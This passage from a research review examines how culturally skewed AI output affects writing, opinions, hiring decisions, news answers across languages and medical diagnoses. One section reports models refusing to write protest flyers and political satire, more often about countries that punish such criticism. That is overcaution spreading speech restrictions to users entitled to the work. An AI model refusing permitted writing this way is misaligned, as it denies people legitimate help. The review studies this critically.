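Overall, participants accepted 12.3% of the suggestions they saw (1,476 of 12,015). This is lower than the 25% and 19% above because those are averages across tasks. People who type a lot by hand see many suggestions and accept few, which lowers the overall rate. Yet about half the final text came from the model, because each accepted suggestion can add several words.

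The model's share of a text, r, depends on four things:

r = (a × n × k) / L

Here a is the acceptance rate, n is the number of suggestions shown, k is the average number of words the writer keeps from each accepted suggestion, and L is the number of words in the final text. Suppose a writer sees 40 suggestions while writing a 60-word text, accepts five of them (12.5%) and keeps six words from each. Then r = (0.125 × 40 × 6) / 60 = 0.5.

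The skew of the final text, S, is a weighted average:

S = r × s + (1 − r) × w

where s is the share of the accepted wording that leans Western and w is the same share for the writer's own words. If s is 60% and w is 20%, then S = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The Western-leaning share has doubled from 20% to 40%, although the writer ignored seven of every eight suggestions. If the writer accepts eight suggestions instead of five, r rises to 0.8 and S to 52%.

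These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the writer accepts skewed and neutral suggestions equally often. A writer who accepted five neutral suggestions and no skewed ones would have the same acceptance rate, but S would be only 10%. The calculation also leaves out any effect a suggestion has on the words the writer types next. The acceptance rate alone is therefore not enough to work out how skewed the final text will be.

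### Drafts of professional email

A complete draft leaves the writer even less to do. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (September 2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues studied 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers. Each wrote three emails to an imagined supervisor in their own language, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote the first unaided and could generate a draft for each of the other two, one direct and one indirect. The indirect style, more typical of Japan, uses more apologies, hedges and polite forms of request. The researchers counted these markers per 100 words.

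Without drafts, Japanese participants used more markers of indirectness in their emails than Americans did, as expected. When participants were given a draft, 87–95% of the words in their final emails came from it. The direct draft lowered the Japanese score by 3.70 markers per 100 words, while the indirect draft changed it by only 0.23. For Americans, the indirect draft raised the score by 4.90 and the direct draft changed it by 0.53.

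Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture. Copying could produce the same result. If nearly all of an email comes from the draft, its score will be close to the draft's, and the measured shift will be largest for people whose unaided emails scored furthest from the draft. Their statistical model supports this explanation. For each additional marker in a person's unaided email, the change in score was 0.93 lower, so the original differences between people almost disappeared. The drafts replaced people's own styles, but the experiment doesn't show that a mismatched draft is more persuasive. Japanese participants kept slightly less of the mismatched draft than of the matched one.

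The effect is probably smaller in ordinary offices. The researchers chose drafts with a strong contrast in style, and nobody sent the emails. The analysis also left out people who did not generate both drafts, who made up 3 of the 89 Japanese participants and 50 of the 139 Americans. Some of these Americans said they preferred to use their own words. Models also wrote more indirectly when the researchers prompted them in Japanese, so a Japanese worker would usually get a better-fitting draft than the direct one in the experiment.

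### Effects on belief

A person can use a model's phrase without sharing the opinion behind it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions directly. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift.

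Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions, so an acceptance rate of zero doesn't mean the suggestions had no influence. The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions on topics such as the death penalty weeks beforehand. The opinions of people given slanted suggestions moved towards the slant, while the control group's opinions did not move.

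Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the suggested arguments fresher in their minds. The last explanation fits most easily with the shift in opinion among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

The experiments measured only short-term effects. A similar earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), described the change in opinion as probably transient. The newer experiments used suggestions with a political slant, and it is still unknown whether repeated suggestions with a cultural slant would change people's values.

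### Effects on hiring decisions

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) simulated a more consequential choice, shortlisting job candidates. The study involved 528 people in the United States and produced 1,526 usable trials across 16 jobs. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four candidates had similar qualifications, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose unaided, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral or favoured one group, either moderately or completely.

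Without recommendations, participants picked mostly white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. That share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. When the AI favoured white candidates in 74% of cases, participants did so in 75%.

One way to express uptake here is to calculate how far people moved from their unaided choices towards the AI's recommendations:

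U = (p − p₀) / (q − p₀)

In this formula, p₀ is the rate at which people favoured white candidates unaided, q is the AI's rate, and p is people's rate after seeing the AI's recommendations. For high-status jobs and an AI that recommended only white candidates, U = (0.904 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.493) = 0.81, meaning participants moved about four-fifths of the way from their unaided rate to the AI's.

Participants followed the AI whether its bias matched common racial stereotypes or contradicted them, which fits automation bias better than selective adherence. But the four main candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one, and many participants may have used it to break a tie. People could follow the AI less often when it recommends a visibly worse candidate.

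People do not always follow recommendations. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* describes a German hiring experiment in which participants were less likely to choose a minority candidate whom the AI had recommended. The researchers suspect that people distrusted the algorithm. Participants without AI chose many minority candidates, so the recommendations had little discrimination to correct.

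### Warnings, experience and prior beliefs

In the autocomplete experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Both groups' opinions shifted as much as those of participants who were not told.

A different kind of disclosure did reduce the use of AI text. Gao and colleagues adapted the essay experiment for 149 Indians and Americans and showed some of them a chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and trust. Seeing the chart lowered the AI's share of the final essays by an average of 20%, with a drop for both nationalities. The essays also contained more unique text, but only when the chart did not compare the AI's values with the participant's own.

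These two results are compatible because one concerns opinions and the other the amount of AI text. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so participants seem to have used the AI less overall rather than rejecting the skewed suggestions specifically. In the worked example, cutting the AI's share from 50% to 40% would lower the Western-leaning wording only from 40% to 36%.

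Explanations may not help either. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports this result for a personnel-selection task. Experience offered little protection in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, where neither previous hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped to predict people's choices. Most participants had only a little hiring experience, so that result alone is weak evidence about experts. But Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

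Studies disagree on whether people's prior beliefs affect how they respond to AI suggestions. Wilson and colleagues found that neither stated beliefs nor unconscious associations about race and status predicted people's response to the AI. Taking a test of unconscious associations first seemed to make people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Even participants who rated the AI's advice as poor often followed it. By contrast, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss the algorithm's bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment in Italy and Germany, reports that a fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of the professionals' own biases.

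### Whether a human in the loop corrects bias

Employers often rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the AI's recommendation before it takes effect. The reviewer can correct a bias only after noticing that something is wrong. In an online experiment, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 people either fair scores for job applicants or scores biased by the applicants' German or Turkish origin. About 60% of those who saw biased scores did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it directly.

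Yet participants changed biased scores more often than fair ones. Some evidently corrected scores that looked wrong without recognising the pattern of bias. This partly supports human review, although more corrections do not guarantee a fair shortlist. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues is less encouraging, because reviewers who follow fair and discriminatory advice equally often are not filtering out the discrimination.

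The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which used a real recruitment platform to compare recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, automated matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those of the AI alone, and more deliberation led to fairer outcomes. However, if recruiters searched by hand for different kinds of jobs than those handled by automated matching, that could account for some of the difference.

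These findings may differ because the reviewers worked in different ways. The recruiters who searched the database started from the CVs, while participants in most of the experiments started from an AI's recommendation, and in one experiment they had less than a minute per CV. Reviewers may do better if they have time to form their own view first, though none of these studies compared the two arrangements directly. Forming a view first protects them only partly. In the experiment with faces, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and still changed it in a third of the cases where the AI's was different.

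The general claim that a human in the loop corrects bias is therefore wrong. Some reviewers correct some of it, and many approve it.

### What the experiments imply about culture

Only some of these studies deal with culture itself, and those mostly measured wording.

| Study | What differed between conditions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Cultural style of an email draft | Wording |
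| Agarwal and colleagues | Access to a model with Western defaults | Wording and choice of topic |
| Gao and colleagues | Information about the AI's values | Share of AI text |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Bias by German or Turkish origin | Simulated hiring decisions |
| Wilson and colleagues | Racial bias | Simulated hiring decisions |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Fair or discriminatory advice | Hiring and lending decisions in an experiment |
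| Experiments reported by Dolan | Political slant | Opinions |
| *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* | Human, automated or combined recruiting | Gender balance of candidate lists |

Only the email experiment varied the cultural style of the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues compared writing with and without suggestions, so their results combine the effect of any autocomplete with the effect of a Western one. A test with a second model that defaulted to Indian examples and phrasing would separate the two effects. The bias against Turkish applicants is close to cultural bias, but it is unequal treatment of a group rather than a preference for one culture's norms.

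People probably follow culturally biased suggestions too, because they follow models on faces, political topics and job candidates, and like to save effort whatever the content. But the size of the effect in those cases can't be assumed to hold for cultural bias. People writing about their own lives know their culture well enough to correct the model, for example by replacing Christmas with Diwali. A recruiter assessing someone from an unfamiliar culture lacks that knowledge, and may also find it harder to notice that a summary treats modesty as a lack of confidence than to notice that every recommended candidate is white. Clinicians and caseworkers have other ways to check a model's output, so separate trials need to measure how often they follow it.

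No known field study links cultural skew in a language model's output to changed decisions about real people. The experiments show directly that skewed suggestions can change people's wording, and they make an effect on decisions plausible, but they don't show how often these effects occur in practice or whom they harm. An employer could test this by randomly assigning recruiters to receive summaries with or without a known cultural skew, then comparing whom they interview. Real applicants could lose out in such a test, so it would be safer to use past applications whose outcomes are already final.

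## News: which sources and viewpoints reach the reader

People who ask a chatbot about the news usually don't know the answer, so they are less able to correct a skewed reply than someone writing about their own favourite festival. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48 countries in which 10% of people used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before. These readers see a single answer, and each step in producing it can favour some cultures' sources over others.

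### From the question to the answer

The BBC's Hindi service had reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. When asked in Hindi for this share, chatbots answered 10–12%, a figure from English-language sources, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The skew could have entered at any of five points.

1. The model rewrites the question as one or more search queries. If it writes them in English, or converts a Hindi name into Latin letters, it may miss Hindi pages.
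2. A search engine looks for matching pages. It can return only pages in its index, which may cover Hindi sites poorly.
3. The system selects a few of the results. It may prefer outlets that the model recognises.
4. The model merges the selected pages. If one gives 7% and another 10–12%, it may report only one figure.
5. The reader sees a fluent answer, perhaps with links. Few readers open them, so the origin of the figure is easy to miss.

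A false assumption in the user's question can also make a chatbot's answers less accurate. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to English questions about real events, the accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%.

AI companies publish little about how their systems search, so researchers have to infer what happens at each step from the questions they send and the sources and answers they get back.

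### Why chatbots did worse on Hindi news

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots with web search on fresh news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, French for Africa, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles are not translations of an English feed. A model turned the articles into 25 questions per service per day, each with five possible answers. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions in the language of the article.

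Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. These scores overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because the correct answer was always among the options. In a one-day check without options, average accuracy was 16–17 points lower.

To find the cause, the researchers had three models classify the 1,497 wrong answers. In 39% of them, the search had found nothing adequate. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right topic with different details, as with the sailors. Retrieval therefore accounted for over 70% of the errors, and misreading a correct page for only 3%. The labels are approximate, since all three models agreed on 55% of the errors.

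A second test supports the same explanation. Turning off web search lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 31 points on the American and Canadian questions but by only 15 points on the Hindi ones, so search was evidently much less useful in Hindi.

In answers to Hindi questions, English Wikipedia received 3.1% of the citations, while the leading Hindi outlet, Aaj Tak, received 2.2%. This is limited evidence that the chatbots used English sources in place of Hindi ones, because the citations covered so many sites that Hindi outlets together may have received far more than English Wikipedia did. English Wikipedia was also among the three most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, yet accuracy in those languages was close to accuracy in English. Using an English source therefore doesn't usually lead to a wrong answer. It does when the source lacks local detail, and many of the Hindi failures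 concerned village incidents or local administration.

The type of story explains part of the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. Comparing only education stories narrowed the gap but did not close it. All the queries also came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search towards English pages. A reader in Delhi might therefore get better answers.

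The scoring used the BBC article as the standard, but an answer that differs from it can still be defensible. For example, the figure of 10–12% may be correct for another year or another definition of a sailor. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong", because the model accurately repeats a source that does not quite match the question.

Law and business also affect which sources appear, so a missing source is not always a sign of cultural bias. Grok 4 cited the BBC 28.5% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and models from developers that respect the restriction will cite it less.

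### Domestic news in Latin America

Kerche and colleagues examined where the sources came from, whereas the BBC questions tested accuracy. They turned each of 1,901 events from spring 2025 in nine Latin American countries into a question and sent it to three search engines and four language models with web search. They varied the user's language and location, for a total of 49,207 requests. A "local" user asked from the country concerned in the local language, and a "tourist" asked from there in English. A "diaspora" user asked from the United States in the local language, and a "foreigner" asked from there in English.

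For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was about 38% for GPT-4o mini and 30% for Perplexity Sonar, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3 in between. Most of the tilt towards foreign outlets was therefore already present in ordinary search, and the language models added to it.

The share of domestic pages a reader sees can depend more on which search engine they use than on whether they use a search engine or a chatbot. In Peru, Google's domestic share differed from that of the other search engines by more than 20 percentage points. Only Brazil and Argentina exceeded 50% on every system. Countries with more registered websites generally had higher domestic shares, and a better language model would not fix a shortage of domestic pages.

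The researchers also measured how often a system returned the same outlets. They picked one outlet at random from each of two responses and calculated the probability, C, that the two matched, averaged over all pairs of responses. The effective number of outlets is then

N = 1 / C

N measures the variety of outlets. If a system drew one outlet per response from 100 equally likely ones, two picks would match one time in 100, and N would be 100. For events in the same country, every language model had a lower N than the search engines when the question was in English. When it was in a local language, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity still had a lower N, but Grok had a higher one. The loss of variety is therefore clearest for people who ask in English, although locals see the most consistent loss of domestic sources.

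The comparison has some weaknesses. For most systems, the researchers counted every page retrieved, but for GPT-4o mini they could see only the pages it cited. The results also don't show a tilt towards the United States in particular, because an Argentine newspaper counts as foreign for an event in Chile, just as an American one does. A higher domestic share isn't always better for readers, especially where the government controls the press. All four models are also old now.

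### Preferences for named outlets

When a search returns several pages, the model has to choose among them, and the outlet's name can affect its choice. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested this by showing twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names and asking which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences that were similar from one model to another.

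The next experiment used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, an American site that puts left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Each model chose one of three articles. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but not the text, models would select a right-leaning article if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

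The AllSides test shows that an outlet's name can outweigh the text, which could disadvantage a good regional newspaper that the model doesn't recognise. In one small hint of this, GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its name, but in only 53% under its handle on X. Relying on an outlet's reputation is not necessarily a fault, because reputation is reasonable evidence of reliability. The AllSides test concerned American politics, so it does not establish a preference for Western outlets over, say, Indian ones.

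Fame alone doesn't explain which outlets the models prefer. Khan, Amani and colleagues searched ten collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared often, but the models ranked it low. They ranked CNN and the BBC high, though both appeared less often.

### When documents disagree

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether models given conflicting facts report both or explain the difference, as a careful journalist would. They assembled up to 34 news articles, about 25,000 words, in two of five languages (Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish). They inserted contradictory invented facts into two of the articles, such as different names for a band's original singer. They asked twelve models about the disputed fact, then swapped the languages of the two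 versions and asked again. If a model switched to the other answer, its choice had followed the language.

The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. With the longest collections, GPT-5.2 gave only one name in 2,385 of 2,400 trials. The prompt asked for only a name, which discouraged comment, but the models still left most contradictions unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction. The models also ran with as little reasoning as possible. Östling and Kurfalı cite other work in which leading models found somewhat more than half of such contradictions when told to look for them.

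Where language made a difference, models from both China and the West tended to pass over facts in Russian. Many also favoured the language of the question. That second tendency might protect local accounts, since a question in Hindi would favour a Hindi page, but only if the search had found one. (The experiment did not include Hindi.)

Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decided at least 90% of the choices, but they appear to have used the wrong total. Their highest count came from GPT-5-mini, which followed the language in 97 comparisons between English and Russian, and picked English in 93 of them. They compare the 97 with a maximum of 1,200, which is the total for all ten pairs of languages. Each pair had 4 topics × 6 combinations of names × 5 prompt languages = 120 comparisons, so language decided 97 / 120, or about 81%, of this model's choices between English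 and Russian. Other counts were lower, but language can clearly have a large effect.

### Chinese and Western models as judges of news

News services can also use models to score articles before deciding what to show. Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025), in *Geopolitical Parallax*, compared Chinese and Western embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers that other programs can compare. Using 658 articles that people had rated, they trained simple classifiers to predict qualities such as fluency and subjectivity from those numbers. They then applied the classifiers to machine-written articles about Palestine and subtracted the average Western score from the average Chinese one:

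Δ = p(Chinese) − p(Western)

Here p is the average predicted probability that an article has a given quality. Δ was −0.109 for subjectivity and +0.041 for novelty, so the Western models made the same coverage look more subjective and less novel. The articles were the same for both groups of models, so the differences must come from the models or their classifiers. National viewpoint may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in size and design.

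A second comparison is much harder to interpret because both the judge and the article changed. Chinese models scored articles about the United States, Western models scored articles about China, and the Chinese models' quality scores were 0.09 lower on average. Either change could explain the difference. Yavuz and colleagues did not test any chatbots on real news, and their results are best taken as a reason to check any automated score for news quality with models of more than one origin.

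### Government limits on speech

A model can also keep a viewpoint from reaching people by refusing to write it. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reported asking ten models in English for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about five places that tolerate such criticism, including Chile and Japan, and 34% of requests about five countries that punish it, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The requests came from Australia, where those countries' laws against such criticism do not apply. The Board warned that models could spread such restrictions beyond the countries that impose them.

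Refusal rates differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about the permissive places and 59% of those about the restrictive countries. Llama 4 Maverick refused no requests about the permissive places and 30% of those about the restrictive countries. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group, so the pattern is avoidable.

Speech laws are unlikely to be the only cause. Taiwan protects political criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four places with permissive speech laws. Developers' caution about sensitive subjects could produce the same pattern. Some refusals mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the king, but a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of what caused its answer.

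The test also covered writing requests rather than questions about the news, and a model that refuses to write a flyer against the Thai king may still describe the protests accurately. When the Board asked for opinions about the same governments, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups.

In a study published in *Nature* and described in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026), researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers link such differences to training text from countries where the government influences what people publish, though they found no evidence that governments had deliberately targeted chatbots. Because this skew exists before the chatbot searches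 for sources, better retrieval might not remove it.

### Why a European study found problems in every language

The gap between Hindi and other languages seems to conflict with the largest study in which journalists judged AI assistants' answers about news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports on this study, a joint project of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. The EBU concluded that assistants misrepresent news whatever the language or country. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, covering the same 30 core questions in 14 languages. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, which the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines as one that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by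 accuracy at 20%.

Even if problems occur in every language, they can be more common in some than in others. In the EBU study, each broadcaster judged about 120 answers, and the share with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters. That range is too wide to be due to chance alone. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, the standard error would be √(0.45 × 0.55 / 120), or about 4.5 points, and nearly all the results would fall between 36% and 54%. The differences could reflect the language, the country or how strictly the journalists judged, and the EBU warns that its study was not designed to separate these causes.

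The two studies also agree more than their main findings suggest. The EBU project did not include Hindi, and in the tests by Suzgun and colleagues, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish all scored within about 2.4 points of English. Neither result suggests that performance is worse in every language other than English. The Hindi gap may have a more specific cause, such as how well search engines index Hindi pages.

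The questions differed too. The EBU's core questions covered subjects reported in many languages, such as Donald Trump's tariffs and whether Türkiye is in the EU. Suzgun and colleagues asked for details from that day's regional news, where a missing local page matters much more. The EBU also asked assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which may have hidden some of their usual tendency to use English sources. Georgia's public broadcaster noted that most answers still relied on English-language summaries.

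Differences in scoring explain much of the gap in error rates. The EBU could count a correct answer with a missing or misleading link as having a significant issue, while Suzgun and colleagues could count it as a success. Timing may also matter, because the EBU project collected its answers in May and June 2025, about eight months earlier than Suzgun and colleagues. Assistants had already been improving, with the share of answers that had significant issues falling from 51% to 37% between the BBC's two rounds of testing.

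One of the EBU's results does point to a difference by language. Assistants were more likely to give no source links when they answered in languages other than English, so readers of those languages had less chance to check what they were told.

Some variation between countries may be harmless. Radio-Canada and the Belgian broadcaster VRT each asked an assistant whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while Perplexity's answer to VRT named the European Union. The EBU presents this as different "facts" for different users, but the broadcasters used different assistants, so location may not be the cause. Emphasising the reader's own region can also be useful if the answer does not imply that other regions are unaffected.

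### What readers believe and which news they choose

These studies measured what chatbots show people. Evidence on what readers then believe comes mostly from surveys. In BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. In an American survey cited by Suzgun and colleagues, about half of the people who use chatbots for news said they had come across information they believed was inaccurate. Readers evidently notice some errors, but a foreign figure in a fluent answer is probably harder to spot than a wrong date because nothing in it looks wrong.

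Readers' existing views may determine whether a skewed answer changes their minds. Kerche and colleagues cite research in which model-written summaries reinforced people's existing views, while summaries with opposing views tended not to change them. The autocomplete experiments in the previous section shifted opinions, but their participants were writing essays rather than reading the news. No known experiment has measured the effect of a culturally skewed news answer. Researchers could randomly give readers in Peru answers about a news event drawn from either Peruvian or foreign outlets, then test what they know and believe about it.

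There is also little evidence on whether chatbots change which news people choose. In the BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, but people often predict their own behaviour wrongly. The *Financial Times* has reported a fall of 25–30% in readers arriving from search, which the EBU links to AI answers that give people less reason to click. That figure covers one British newspaper and does not isolate the effect of AI. Kerche and colleagues warn that domestic outlets in Latin America could lose visitors and income in the same way, but they did not measure the outlets' traffic.

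## Medicine: when a patient's culture should change the answer and when it should not

In medicine, one can often decide in advance whether a patient's culture should affect the answer. For example, praying at a mosque should not change a diagnosis, but fasting should change the advice about taking tablets. Researchers have tested models on both kinds of question and have begun to test whether doctors follow the models' recommendations.

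### Exam questions with cultural details

In January 2026, Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri published the most detailed test of whether diagnoses stay the same when cultural details are added to a question. They had a language model edit 150 medical licensing questions for three groups: Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians. Each question had three versions per group. One stated the patient's identity, one added a cultural setting such as evening prayer, and one did both. This produced 1,350 edited questions, or 1,650 with the originals and the neutral control set.

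They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, and two sizes of Google's medical model, MedGemma. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the three groups, when the models replied with only the letter of an answer.

| Model | Original | Neutral sentence | Identity only | Setting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 90.4% | 90.7% | 86.4% |
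| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.0% | 72.7% | 69.6% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 54.0% | 52.7% | 52.0% | 53.3% | 50.0% |

In every model except MedGemma-27B, accuracy with a single cultural cue was less than one point lower than with the neutral sentence. Using the two cues together lowered accuracy further in all five models.

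A small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The researchers therefore also calculated a harmful flip rate:

H = (questions right in the original but wrong after the edit) / (questions right in the original)

They used it for a second format, in which the models wrote two or three sentences of explanation before answering. GPT-5.2 answered 134 of the 147 usable original questions correctly. With both Indigenous cues, it got nine of those 134 wrong, so H = 9 / 134 = 6.7%. The rate was 6.0% for the Muslim versions and 3.7% for the Southeast Asian ones.

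The formula leaves out improvements. GPT-5.2 corrected four of its original mistakes in the Indigenous versions, two in the Muslim versions and four in the Southeast Asian ones. A harmful flip is also not necessarily a sign of prejudice. A model that is right nine times in ten has far more right answers than wrong ones, so even random changes to its answers will tend to lower its accuracy. The harmful-flip rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate for a harmless edit.

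### Checking the statistics

On the set of 150 questions, GPT-5.2's drop from 92.67% to an average of 86.44% is a loss of about nine questions. It lost three with the neutral sentence alone, so about six are attributable to culture.

The paper reports that accuracy differed between versions with p < 10⁻¹⁴, meaning that chance would almost never produce differences so large. That looks too small for a loss of nine questions. The paper used Cochran's Q, a test for right-or-wrong results on the same questions under several conditions:

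Q = (k − 1)(kΣC² − T²) / (kT − ΣR²)

Here k is the number of versions, C is the number of correct answers in one version, T is the total number of correct answers, and R is the number of versions of one question that the model got right. For GPT-5.2's original questions and the three sets with both cues, the values of C are 139, 131, 128 and 130. The paper doesn't give R, but Q is largest and p smallest when the model's mistakes overlap as much as those totals allow. In that case, Q is about 24.7 and p is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With all 11 versions of each question, the smallest possible p is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. GPT-5.2's published accuracy therefore can't produce the reported figure.

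The evidence is weaker than even these best cases suggest. In the format with explanations, nine answers got worse and four got better in the Indigenous versions. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time. For the Muslim versions, where eight got worse and two got better, it would occur 11% of the time. But when the models gave only a letter, accuracy with both cues was lower than in the neutral version for every model and every group. Those 15 comparisons share the same 150 questions, so they are not independent, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why all of them show a drop.

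The effect might still come from the amount of new text rather than its cultural content. The neutral set added one sentence, while the versions with both cues also changed the description of the patient and the setting. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) reworded medical questions without changing the meaning and counted how often the model's answer changed. Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home when the rewording affected 5% of the text, and 14% when it affected 60%. A fair control for two cultural cues would therefore need two neutral details of about the same length.

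When asked to explain their answers, four of the five models, including Llama, changed no answers after the neutral sentence. This result is also odd, because the same sentence lowered Llama's accuracy by four points when it gave only a letter, and cultural edits changed 20–33% of its answers with explanations. Researchers should rerun the neutral condition before treating zero as the normal level of noise.

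Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri also used GPT-5.2 to identify explanations that referred to the patient's culture, and report that more than half of these accompanied a wrong answer. For DeepSeek-R1, they count 193 wrong answers with cultural explanations in the versions with only an identity cue. But their reported accuracy for those versions implies only about 28 errors of any kind, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The counts for GPT-5.2 are consistent with its accuracy, and 18 of its 35 cultural explanations in those versions accompanied a wrong answer. But the cause is uncertain, since a model might go wrong because it relied on the patient's culture, or mention culture because it had found no better clue.

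The researchers' reading of the flagged explanations supports the first possibility in some cases. Models claimed without evidence that a disease was more common in the patient's group, or blamed symptoms on a diet not mentioned in the question. This is cultural bias in the strict sense because the model filled in missing information with an assumption about how people in that culture live.

### Religion in a larger set of questions

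In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested nine models on 2,364 exam questions, adding one sentence to each, such as "The patient is Muslim". The large number of questions makes small effects easier to measure. GPT-5.1 scored 89.21% on the original questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.63 percentage points when the patient was described as Muslim, 0.84 as Catholic, 0.67 as atheist and 0.80 as heterosexual. These similar drops suggest that GPT-5.1 was reacting to an added sentence about identity rather than to Islam.

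The other models show a similar pattern. On average across all nine models, the sentence identifying the patient as Muslim lowered scores by 1.3 points, and the one identifying the patient as heterosexual lowered them by 1.2. This fits the smaller benchmark, where an identity cue alone had little more effect than the neutral sentence in most models. The results don't show whether identity and setting do more harm together, because Testoni and Calixto didn't add settings such as mosques, festivals or family gatherings.

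Sexual orientation had a clear effect on accuracy. Describing the patient as homosexual lowered the accuracy of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, by 7.21 points, compared with 2.65 points when the patient was described as heterosexual. GPT-5.1 lost 1.35 points when it chose from a list and 3.81 when it answered in its own words. In one case, cirrhosis had caused a patient's kidney failure. When the patient was described as homosexual, GPT-5.1 attributed it to HIV instead, although nothing in the case pointed to HIV.

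GPT-5.1 remained highly confident in that wrong answer. Testoni and Calixto measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how consistent the answers were. If a hospital used such a score to decide which cases a doctor must review, a consistent stereotype would pass without review. Deleting the patient's orientation or religion from the record is not a good solution either, because doctors sometimes need that information.

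### Race, income and ethnicity

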